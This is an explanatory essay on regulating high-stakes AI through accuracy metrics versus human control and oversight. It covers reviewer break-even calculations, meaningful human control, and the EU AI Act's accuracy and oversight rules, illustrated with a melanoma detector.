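# Regulating AI through control and oversight rather than accuracy

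## Two ways to judge a high-stakes AI system

Hospitals, banks, courts, welfare offices and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that can deny a person treatment or a loan, or take away their liberty or life. Regulators set the terms for using such systems and have two broad ways of judging them. They can check how often a system's outputs are right, or whether people remain in control of it, meaning that someone understands it, watches it, and can correct or stop it. Many rules combine the two, and the mix varies considerably between medicine, banking, road transport and the development of the most advanced AI models.

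Suppose a program reads a chest scan and marks it as free of cancer, and the patient goes home. A regulator who cares about accuracy would run the program on old scans whose outcomes doctors already know and count the mistakes. A regulator who cares about control would go to the hospital and check whether a radiologist looks at the scan before the patient leaves, whether she has the time and training to disagree, and whether her disagreement changes the record. That regulator would also ask whether anyone can switch the program off when it starts to fail, and who answers to the patient if it was wrong. A very accurate program can do badly on this second test if nobody is able to stop it, and a mediocre one can do well if a careful radiologist catches most of what it misses.

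### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. It doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms, so medical testers usually report two more figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have cancer. A program that clears everybody is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. A program that finds 8 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flags 50 of the 990 healthy patients has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of about 95% and an accuracy of 94.8%. Almost any hospital would prefer the second program, even though it is less accurate.

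Improving one of these figures usually worsens the other. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how the law puts people into automated decisions, notes that a program set to catch more cancerous skin lesions will typically also flag more harmless ones. Somebody has to choose the balance based on how bad each mistake is, and test scans can't settle that. Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer to compare with. There usually is one eventually for scans, but often not for a loan refusal, because the bank never learns whether the applicant it turned away would have repaid.

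### Control and oversight

People use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, in law as much as in conversation. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines control as operational, acting before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens either afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it serves to find failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. For example, a hard limit on the dose an infusion pump can deliver is control, while a committee's review of last month's missed cancers is oversight. The paper also counts attacking a system before release to find its weak points as oversight, because finding a fault doesn't prevent a failure until someone uses a control to deal with it.

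Control needs either limits written in advance or a person judging in real time. Engineers can write such limits for a fuel injection pump, because they know the situations it can face, but not for a system whose setting and scope keep changing. Real-time judgment fails when the system is too fast or when nobody understands its outputs well enough. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models changing the code of complex software, where even the active developers often don't grasp what a change will do. Oversight after the event depends on noticing the failure and being able to undo it. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers a day late, but a hospital that discovers a missed tumour half a year late has fewer options.

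Control also comes in degrees. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends the whole process, from an intervention, which changes one decision and lets the system carry on. A plant operator might reject one warning that a pump is about to fail, temporarily raise the warning threshold, or take over entirely and hand back control later. An overseer who can only stop the whole process will probably hesitate to do so over one doubtful scan.

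Laws use "oversight" more loosely than Manheim and Homewood do. In rules such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, "human oversight" covers the work of people assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the harm it may do. This includes much of what Manheim and Homewood would call control. A person assigned this work is an overseer, and a person who must approve each output before it takes effect is a "human in the loop".

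### What a regulator can require

Whichever quality a regulator cares about, it must also decide what the rule will require. The rule can require a result, such as the program finding at least 90% of cancers in a stated group of patients. It can require a design feature, such as a screen on which the radiologist can change the program's reading. Or it can require the hospital to manage risk by listing how the program might fail, putting someone in charge of each danger, watching for trouble and revising its precautions.

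A rule that sets a required result lets developers choose how to reach it, but the regulator needs a measure that people accept and a test that developers cannot memorize. An inspector can check a design feature in an afternoon, but a feature that works, such as a button, may never be used. Risk-management rules make sense when the firm knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong. However, a firm can produce excellent documents about a process that never finds a problem.

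A regulator can set requirements for either results or design features when regulating both accuracy and oversight. It could require a result from oversight, such as radiologists in a trial correcting at least 60% of the program's misses, and it could regulate accuracy by requiring a schedule of retesting. Manheim and Homewood object that the EU AI Act assumes that oversight works, without evidence or clear requirements. Requiring a specific result from oversight would partly answer their objection.

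### From the model to the system around it

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe or fit for its use. For a model on its own, this is mostly test scores. But a hospital uses a socio-technical system, which consists of the model and its users, interface, procedures, incentives and organisation. Assuring that whole system requires proving different things than assuring the model alone.

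Manheim and Homewood illustrate this with a production line where a machine makes parts and a human inspector throws out the bad ones. A manager can describe the same line as an automated process with a separate person overseeing it, or as one system with a human in the loop. In the second description, the figure that matters is how many faulty parts reach customers, and that may depend on the inspector's quota and the length of her shift as much as on the machine.

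The burden of proof also shifts. Manheim and Homewood argue that whoever develops or deploys a system must make the case that its supervision is sufficient for the particular risk, and that pointing to a human in the loop is not enough. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A change in use can invalidate that argument even if the model stays the same. In their example, the safety plan for a self-driving car relies on a passenger being able to take the wheel when rain obscures the sensors, but an operator then uses the car to carry children, who can't take over.

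This splits the evidence between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, can test the model. Only the deployer, which uses the system, knows how many scans a radiologist has to review in a morning.

Much of the support for the wider view comes from past accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, as Crootof and colleagues retell it, the staff of a nuclear plant took actions that uncovered the reactor core. An investigator who blamed only operator error would have missed that the instruments had shown an open valve as closed and that none showed whether water covered the core. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. A display indicated which station controlled the steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain, then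 committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

Crootof and colleagues blame what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices something the machine does badly, adds a person who does it well, and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. But the combination also has faults of its own, so they want regulators to govern the whole system instead of treating the person as a fix for the machine's weaknesses.

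### When a reviewer adds errors

A small calculation shows how a sensible-looking review can make decisions worse. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 yes-or-no decisions made by an AI system, so each override either corrects an error or creates one. She corrects 40% of the system's wrong outputs (her catch rate) and wrongly changes 2% of its correct ones (her false override rate).

| | Model 95% accurate | Model 99% accurate |
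|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 200 | 40 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 490 | 258 |

She is equally skilled in both columns. With the weaker model, she removes ten more errors than she introduces. With the better model, she has few errors to catch and 9,900 correct outputs she could make wrong, and her review more than doubles the total number of errors.

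To find where review stops helping, write e for the model's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate. Out of every case reviewed, she corrects a share c × e and spoils a share f × (1 − e). Review reduces errors only when the first is larger:

c × e > f × (1 − e), which rearranges to e > f / (c + f).

With these figures, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 4.8%. A model with a lower error rate does better without her. She is 20 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. For her overrides to improve results, that ratio must be above 19 when the model is 95% accurate, which she narrowly achieves, and above 99 when it is 99% accurate.

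Some errors in a hospital do more harm than others, and a simple count ignores this. Suppose that letting one of the model's errors stand does k times as much harm as an error created by a false override. The break-even rate becomes f / (kc + f). If a missed error does five times as much harm, the rate falls to just under 1%, and review of the 99% accurate model is barely worthwhile, because its 40 corrections prevent as much harm as 200 false overrides would do, and it introduces 198. At ten times the harm, the rate falls to 0.5%. If missed errors do only half as much harm as false overrides, it rises to about 9%. The direction of an override also matters. A radiologist who wrongly changes "clear" to "cancer" causes an unnecessary biopsy, while one who wrongly changes "cancer" to "clear" causes a missed cancer, which is the kind of error she was there to prevent. A serious test would therefore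 measure c and f separately for each direction.

The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change, is easy to collect but is a poor measure of any of this. In the example, it is 3.9% with the weaker model and 2.4% with the better one. About half of the overrides are right with the weaker model and about one in six with the better one, but calculating those shares requires knowing the true answers.

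The calculation also holds c and f fixed, but in practice both vary with people's behaviour. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing evidence against it, lowers the catch rate. Herrmann treats over-trust, meaning more trust than the system's reliability warrants, and under-trust as opposite failures. Under-trust leads to unneeded checking and worse overall performance, and here it would appear as a higher false override rate. Crootof and colleagues add that people lose skills they no longer practise, and that it is awkward to ask them to monitor a system designed to outperform them. Experiments on overseers can measure some of these effects. Without such measurements, there is little support for claiming that review helps or harms in the case of a given system.

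In an extreme case, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to identify benefit fraud, charge people with it and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that put its error rate at 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the reviewers' effect. Still, when the error rate is anywhere near 93%, even a poor reviewer should reduce it, and a regulator shouldn't accept a process in which 44% of allegations are wrong just because it is an improvement.

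### Reasons for involving people that do not depend on fewer errors

Some reasons for keeping a person involved still hold when the calculation above gives a bad result. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a lawmaker may have in mind. Only the corrective role is directly about getting better answers, and it covers more than plain mistakes. It includes fitting a general recommendation to an unusual case, as when a physician knows that her patient refuses blood transfusions but the software treats them as an option. It also includes correcting a result that fits the statistics but reflects a bias society rejects.

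A person in a resilience role handles breakdowns, like the pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive. Such a person may be worth having even if their everyday interventions do slight harm. Friction roles use human slowness. For example, a regulator worried about high-speed trading could require a person to approve each trade. In an interface role, someone helps others use the system, for instance by turning a patient's vague complaint into terms the software can process.

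Other roles concern what a decision-maker owes to the person affected. Someone facing a long prison sentence may want reasons, which a human can give and many models cannot. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whose study Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more. Dignitary roles rest on the idea that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats them as an object, or at least denies them the chance to respond. An accountability role puts someone in a position to take responsibility for the outcome.

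The other roles on the list are less admirable. A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about the risk. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job, which professions tend to defend by citing error correction. The accountability role can become what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone," in which the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

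These roles call for different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the output, while a person who explains decisions must understand how the machine reached them but need not be able to change them. A person who is there to take the blame needs no power at all. Crootof and colleagues ask lawmakers to state which role they intend, because otherwise nobody can design for it or check whether it works. They also accept that a role may be worth some loss of performance. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, they write, dignity and the need for reasons might still count in favour of keeping the judge at the centre of sentencing.

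The break-even calculation at least shows how many errors such choices add. With the 99% accurate model, the reviewer adds 158 errors in 10,000 cases. If her purpose is to hear people out and give them reasons, some of those errors may be avoidable, because she could do both and refer doubtful cases elsewhere without the power to override the model.

### Meaningful human control

The most developed account of why human control is worth having came out of a dispute over weapons. In 2012 the US Department of Defense directed that autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes as arguably the first official reference to human control. The more famous phrase, "meaningful human control", goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign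 group Article 36 called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. Meaningful human control was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), but the term still has no agreed definition.

The word "meaningful" was there to exclude control in which a person only presses a button when a computer prompts them, which Article 36 (2015) said in a later briefing was not enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why having an operator somewhere "in the kill chain" is also too little, because such operators lack information and time, and people tend to accept what an automated system proposes. The word "control" was a problem too. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, pointed out that others had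 taken up the phrase without the words "individual attacks", so it was unclear whether people were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account from a single person to people and machines acting together, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

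The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, both in situations that occurred and in ones that did not. If there had been children at the target, for example, the system would have detected them and acted differently. The paper illustrates a failure with a program that sorts photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Its accuracy is perfect, but only because the wolves in its pictures stand in snow and the huskies don't. It is tracking the snow rather than the animals, so it would label a husky in snow a wolf. A better accuracy test would have included huskies in snow, but the tester would first have had to suspect that the program was relying on the background.

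The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and appreciates their moral responsibility for it. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver could not choose well at the time of the crash, and responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. Kozlovski (2025) stresses in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a company cannot meet the condition just by picking a safety driver or an engineer to be responsible. The person also needs suitable training and a workable way to act on that responsibility.

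The theory has gaps as a regulatory test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad ends. Kozlovski adds that reasons sometimes don't favour any one action, and it is then unclear what tracking them would involve. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a related problem for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent can follow the immediate reasons behind a request perfectly but fail to follow the more distant ones. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats the two conditions as high-level design requirements that still lacked general properties for engineers to build towards. Regulators cannot yet score a system's tracking the way they can measure its sensitivity.

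Scholars also disagree about when in a system's life people should exercise control. Some legal scholars hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require this, because in their account a system may track the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* uses the word "control" more broadly. It separates direct control, such as an operator's ability to override, from indirect control, which is the trust one can place in the system's performance. Under that definition, evidence of accuracy is also evidence of indirect control.

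Michael Santoro makes the strongest claim for design in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, soldiers in a combat zone encounter a white van after an uncertain report has linked a white van to a threat. They could miss a real attacker or kill civilians, and any rule that reduces one risk raises the other. Santoro argues that commanders and lawmakers should set the balance in advance, in doctrine and in the system's settings, because an exhausted operator with seconds to decide will not set it consistently. In the break-even formula, this means the overseer should not choose k. Santoro would still have people monitor the system in use for drift and strange patterns across many engagements, and step in when the system as a whole is failing.

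His case is good where time is short and the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". He also argues that any cue systematic enough to guide human judgment could in principle go into a model. This is true, but it doesn't mean anyone has done so for the system in question. Much high-stakes AI also works at a slower pace, under overseers who know things the system doesn't. The physician whose patient refuses blood transfusions has such knowledge and usually has time to use it.

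## The EU AI Act: accuracy and human oversight in one law

The EU AI Act requires both accuracy and human oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, with the heaviest duties on the high-risk class. Article 15 covers accuracy, Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use these systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) works through the accuracy rules using a program that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The same program is also a good test of the oversight rules.

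### How a melanoma detector becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The melanoma detector would probably be high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device.

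Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, start from the system's intended purpose, which the Commission determines from the instructions, sales material and technical documents together. A company can't avoid the high-risk classification through a disclaimer in its terms of service if its marketing promotes the high-risk use.

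Whether human involvement changes the classification is less clear. Two summaries of the draft, Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), list human involvement or oversight among the points it clarifies. The draft's chapter on general principles, which applies to both routes, doesn't mention either. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a preparatory task or improve work a person has already finished. This exemption depends on what the system contributes to the decision, so assigning someone to watch it isn't enough. The exemption doesn't cover the Annex I route, so a dermatologist's review would not take the melanoma detector out of the high-risk class.

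The guidelines are still a draft and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy.

### What "appropriate" accuracy means

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article doesn't specify a figure or a metric. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. In the technical documentation, it must also justify its choice of metrics and state the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.

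The Act also uses "accuracy" in a broader sense than the share of outputs that are correct. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail. The decision defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as one of several possible metrics.

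The melanoma detector shows why the Commission needed that distinction. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin cancer app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people in 100,000 have melanoma. The table compares a program that clears everybody, like the one in the earlier scan example, with a real detector at two settings. The cautious setting refers patients readily, and the strict one refers only those with the most suspicious moles.

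| | Clears everybody | Cautious setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 200 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Healthy people referred | 0 | 4,990 | 100 |
| Statistical accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | none referred | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 79.9% |

Precision is the share of referred people who have melanoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so healthy people don't dominate the result. The setting that finds the most cancers has the lowest statistical accuracy, below that of a program that finds none.

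The app's figure came from a headline about accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean something narrower, the share of cleared people who are healthy. In this population, clearing everyone would also score 99.8% on that measure. The app may well be good, but nobody can tell from this number without knowing who took the test and how many of them had cancer.

### Four choices behind the number

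Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a provider can call its system accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the pass mark. They call these choices "techno-normative", because each is a technical decision that also settles whose risks count for more.

Choosing a metric means deciding which mistakes matter. Precision doesn't count missed melanomas, and sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, doesn't count needless referrals. A provider could give missed melanomas extra weight, like the factor k in the earlier review calculation. In the table, the cautious setting finds 60 more melanomas than the strict one but refers 4,890 more healthy people, so it is better only if one missed melanoma is worse than about 82 needless referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using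 such a factor at all assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject.

Balancing metrics can hide this judgment. Developers often combine precision (P) and sensitivity (S) into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × S / (β² × P + S)

A higher β gives sensitivity more influence. With β at 1, the usual setting, the strict detector scores 0.57 and the cautious one only 0.07. The cautious detector scores higher only once β reaches about 7. A provider that considers a missed melanoma as bad as 100 needless referrals should choose the cautious detector, but an F-score with β at 1, or even at 5, would rank the strict one higher. An outside auditor who saw only the score would struggle to work out the value judgment behind it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the metrics separately. The Act requires separate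 figures for different groups of people but doesn't explicitly require them for different metrics.

A more practical difficulty is that test data for rare diseases contain few positive cases. A representative sample of 10,000 people would contain about 20 melanomas. If the detector finds 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Testing all 100,000 people in the table, and finding 180 of 200 melanomas, would still leave an interval from 85% to 94%. Estimates for particular groups are much less precise. If two of the 20 melanomas are on dark skin, the measured sensitivity for people with dark skin can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

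The obvious remedy is to collect test photographs from clinics, where melanoma is common. If half of 1,000 such photographs show melanoma and the cautious detector keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision is about 95%, compared with 3.5% in the general population. Both figures are correct, but a GP who has read only the clinic figure will greatly overestimate the chance that a referred patient has melanoma.

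Developers usually use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of, say, men and women the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this gets hard when sex, age, ethnicity and diagnosis all have to match at once. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients and still include hardly any Black women. When the data include several photographs of one patient, splitting them by patient instead of by photograph gives a better idea of how the detector will do on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the features of individual photographs. Developers can estimate the uncertainty in a score by drawing many alternative test sets from the same data and seeing how much the score varies, but this cannot make up for patients who were never in the data.

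The pass mark depends on the job the detector will do. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that it must perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements GP visits for the general population, a lower mark may be enough. When the mark is based on human performance, the provider also has to choose which humans to compare the detector with, since the average dermatologist and the best one perform differently. The provider must also decide how to treat uncertainty. A detector that finds 18 of 20 melanomas has a measured sensitivity of 90%, which passes an 85% mark, but the lower end of its confidence interval is well below 85%.

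### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 doesn't require a human in the loop for most high-risk systems, although Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately restricts some fully automated decisions.

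Suppose a regional health service installs the melanoma detector in its general practices. A GP photographs a mole, and the program either refers the patient to a dermatologist or clears them. The GP is the overseer, and Article 14 lists what the program must enable her to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The GP must be able to understand the detector's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so that she can notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Understanding the limits might mean knowing that the test data contained few melanomas on dark skin. Monitoring is hard because she will rarely see the detector fail. At the strict setting, it misses one melanoma for every 1,250 people it checks. If she uses it on 250 people a year, it will miss a melanoma about once every five years, and she will only find out if the patient comes back or a hospital tells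 her. She can notice on her own that a camera produces blurred pictures, but detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% would require someone to combine results from many practices.

She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act mentions this in particular for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the detector does. The duty is about awareness, but a GP who knows that people over-rely on software can still do so herself at the end of a long clinic. A provider could add a warning to the screen and cite it as evidence of compliance. A stronger design would have the GP record her own opinion before seeing the program's, although Article 14 doesn't specify this. Experiments on overseers could test whether either approach changes what doctors do.

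The next ability is interpreting the output correctly. At the cautious setting, about one referred patient in 29 has melanoma. If the screen shows "melanoma suspected" in red, the GP may treat the result as a diagnosis. Showing the one-in-29 figure instead helps her explain the result to the patient. To show the right figure, the provider needs to know how common melanoma is among the practice's patients.

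Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Whether this helps depends on which patients she sees. The dermatologist sees only referred patients, so she can correct a false alarm but will never see a missed melanoma. Only the GP can catch those, and only if the practice's software lets her refer someone the detector has cleared. An override button on the dermatologist's screen could therefore meet the wording of Article 14 without catching any missed melanomas, the errors that can kill patients.

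Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The detector is technically easy to stop, but if the health service has meanwhile let its dermatology clinics shrink, stopping it may leave patients unsafe, with nobody else to check their moles.

### Two people for biometric identification

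Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it.

The word "separately" matters because a second check helps less when both checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both. If the second checker always agrees with the first, 10% still get through. Two checkers looking at the same blurred image and the same similarity score will probably fall somewhere in between. Requiring both checkers to confirm a match also means rejecting more true matches. If each independently rejects 10% of them, the rule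 rejects 19%.

EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the safeguard can be removed where it may be needed most. The rule also sets the number of people who must check a match but no standard for how well they check it. Still, an inspector can find out whether two people confirmed a match, while compliance with most of Article 14 is harder to verify.

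### What passes to the deployer

Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

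A person can have competence, training or authority without having the other two. A GP may be good at recognising melanoma but have no training on the detector. She may have both and still lack authority, if her practice requires a manager's permission to refer a patient the program has cleared. Oversight also takes time, which the Act covers at most indirectly, through "support". At the cautious setting, the 5,170 referrals in the table would take dermatologists about 860 hours at ten minutes each. If the health service has only 400 hours available, patients wait, or each appointment lasts less than five minutes.

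The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers of all AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement that people overseeing high-risk systems be competent and trained is a separate duty.

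Before sale, the provider can prove how the detector performs on test photographs, with confidence intervals and separate results for different groups. It can also show that the screen presents results clearly, that overrides change the record and that the stop function works, and it can watch doctors use the detector in a trial. It cannot prove what a particular practice's patients will be like, which cameras the practice will buy, how long appointments will last, or whether a GP who often overrides the detector will get into trouble with her manager. Only the deployer can supply evidence on those points, and most of it will exist only after use begins.

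Assessing how well the detector and the GP work together requires both sets of evidence. The strict setting clears 80 people with melanoma and 99,700 healthy people. If the GP refers 40% of the wrongly cleared patients and 2% of the rightly cleared ones, the same rates as the reviewer in the earlier calculation, she finds 32 more melanomas and sends 1,994 more healthy people to a dermatologist. That is about 62 needless referrals for each extra melanoma. Switching the detector to the cautious setting would find 60 more melanomas, at about 82 needless referrals each. If these figures were real, the health service would want to compare the two options before choosing a setting. But the provider controls the settings and the deployer has the GPs, and none of the three articles requires either of them to measure the two options together. Medical device law may require clinical evidence that fills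 part of this gap, but many Annex III systems are not covered by a comparable law.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU law does for many products. The law sets essential requirements, and standards bodies work out how to meet them. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

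The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its appearance in the Official Journal to 14 October. This standard covers the provider's internal procedures for quality management. The standards on accuracy and human oversight were still in development in October, so the provider of a melanoma detector could use a finished standard to show that its internal procedures were in order, but had none yet for showing that the detector found melanomas.

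The finished accuracy standard is unlikely to set a minimum level of accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to set out how providers should select, measure and document metrics, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgments and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many fields. The Act also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but the researchers found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

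The Commission gave the standards bodies even less guidance on human oversight than on accuracy. Its request has several paragraphs on accuracy, which cover metrics and tools specific to certain systems where justified. The section on human oversight only requires the standards to cover everything in Article 14. The general part of the request refers to specific requirements in both sections for standards tailored to particular systems or sectors, but the oversight section contains none.

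The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules largely because of these delays and late preparations by national authorities. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for Annex I products, including the melanoma detector, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

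The delay also affects detectors sold before the deadline. If one unit of a detector model is lawfully on the market before the rules apply, the provider can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A provider could therefore launch a detector in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years, though medical device law would still apply. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties for medical AI aren't settled yet.

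The Commission must publish further guidelines by 1 August 2027, before the deadlines, to help providers of Annex I systems comply with the Act. The May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, so it does not help the melanoma detector's provider decide whether 60% sensitivity is appropriate or whether a GP's oversight is effective.

### Should the law set thresholds?

One objection is that "appropriate" and "effective" are too vague to enforce. A provider could choose the strict setting, report 99.8% accuracy, describe an override button and a training course, and claim compliance. Under the EU's approach to product law, essential requirements must be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even without standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that this has worked reasonably well for products such as lifts and machinery, but they think it is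 much harder for AI and worry that providers will fall back on superficial tests.

They nevertheless defend the open wording. No single accuracy figure could suit a melanoma detector, an exam-grading program and a system that ranks job applicants. Even for the same detector, the right minimum depends on whether it replaces a dermatologist or helps a GP. A fixed minimum sensitivity of 90% would rule out the strict setting even in a region with so few dermatologists that 4,990 needless referrals would delay treatment for people who have cancer. No single oversight rule could suit every case either, because a GP with ten minutes and an operator watching an automated safety system with seconds to react need different powers.

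This is a good argument against one threshold for every system, but it doesn't show that a provider should be allowed to sell a system without stating a threshold for its particular use. The law could require the provider to commit to minimum figures before running the final test, explain which harms it weighed, and say what would make it withdraw the product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues propose something similar for accuracy, asking providers to document how they set the threshold and the value judgments behind it. They add that auditors and authorities will need the expertise to challenge those judgments.

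The Act requires more specific evidence for accuracy than for oversight. The provider must declare accuracy levels and justify its metrics, so an authority can ask why a declared sensitivity of 60% is appropriate. For human oversight, the technical documentation must include an assessment of the measures needed, but it need not contain a catch rate or a false override rate. The provider could estimate both in a trial with GPs and publish them with the trial's conditions, such as ten minutes per patient. The health service could then compare those conditions with the ones in its own clinics. If its GPs had only four minutes, it would know that the provider's evidence did not cover its planned use of the detector.

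## American medical software: when a doctor's review replaces proof of accuracy

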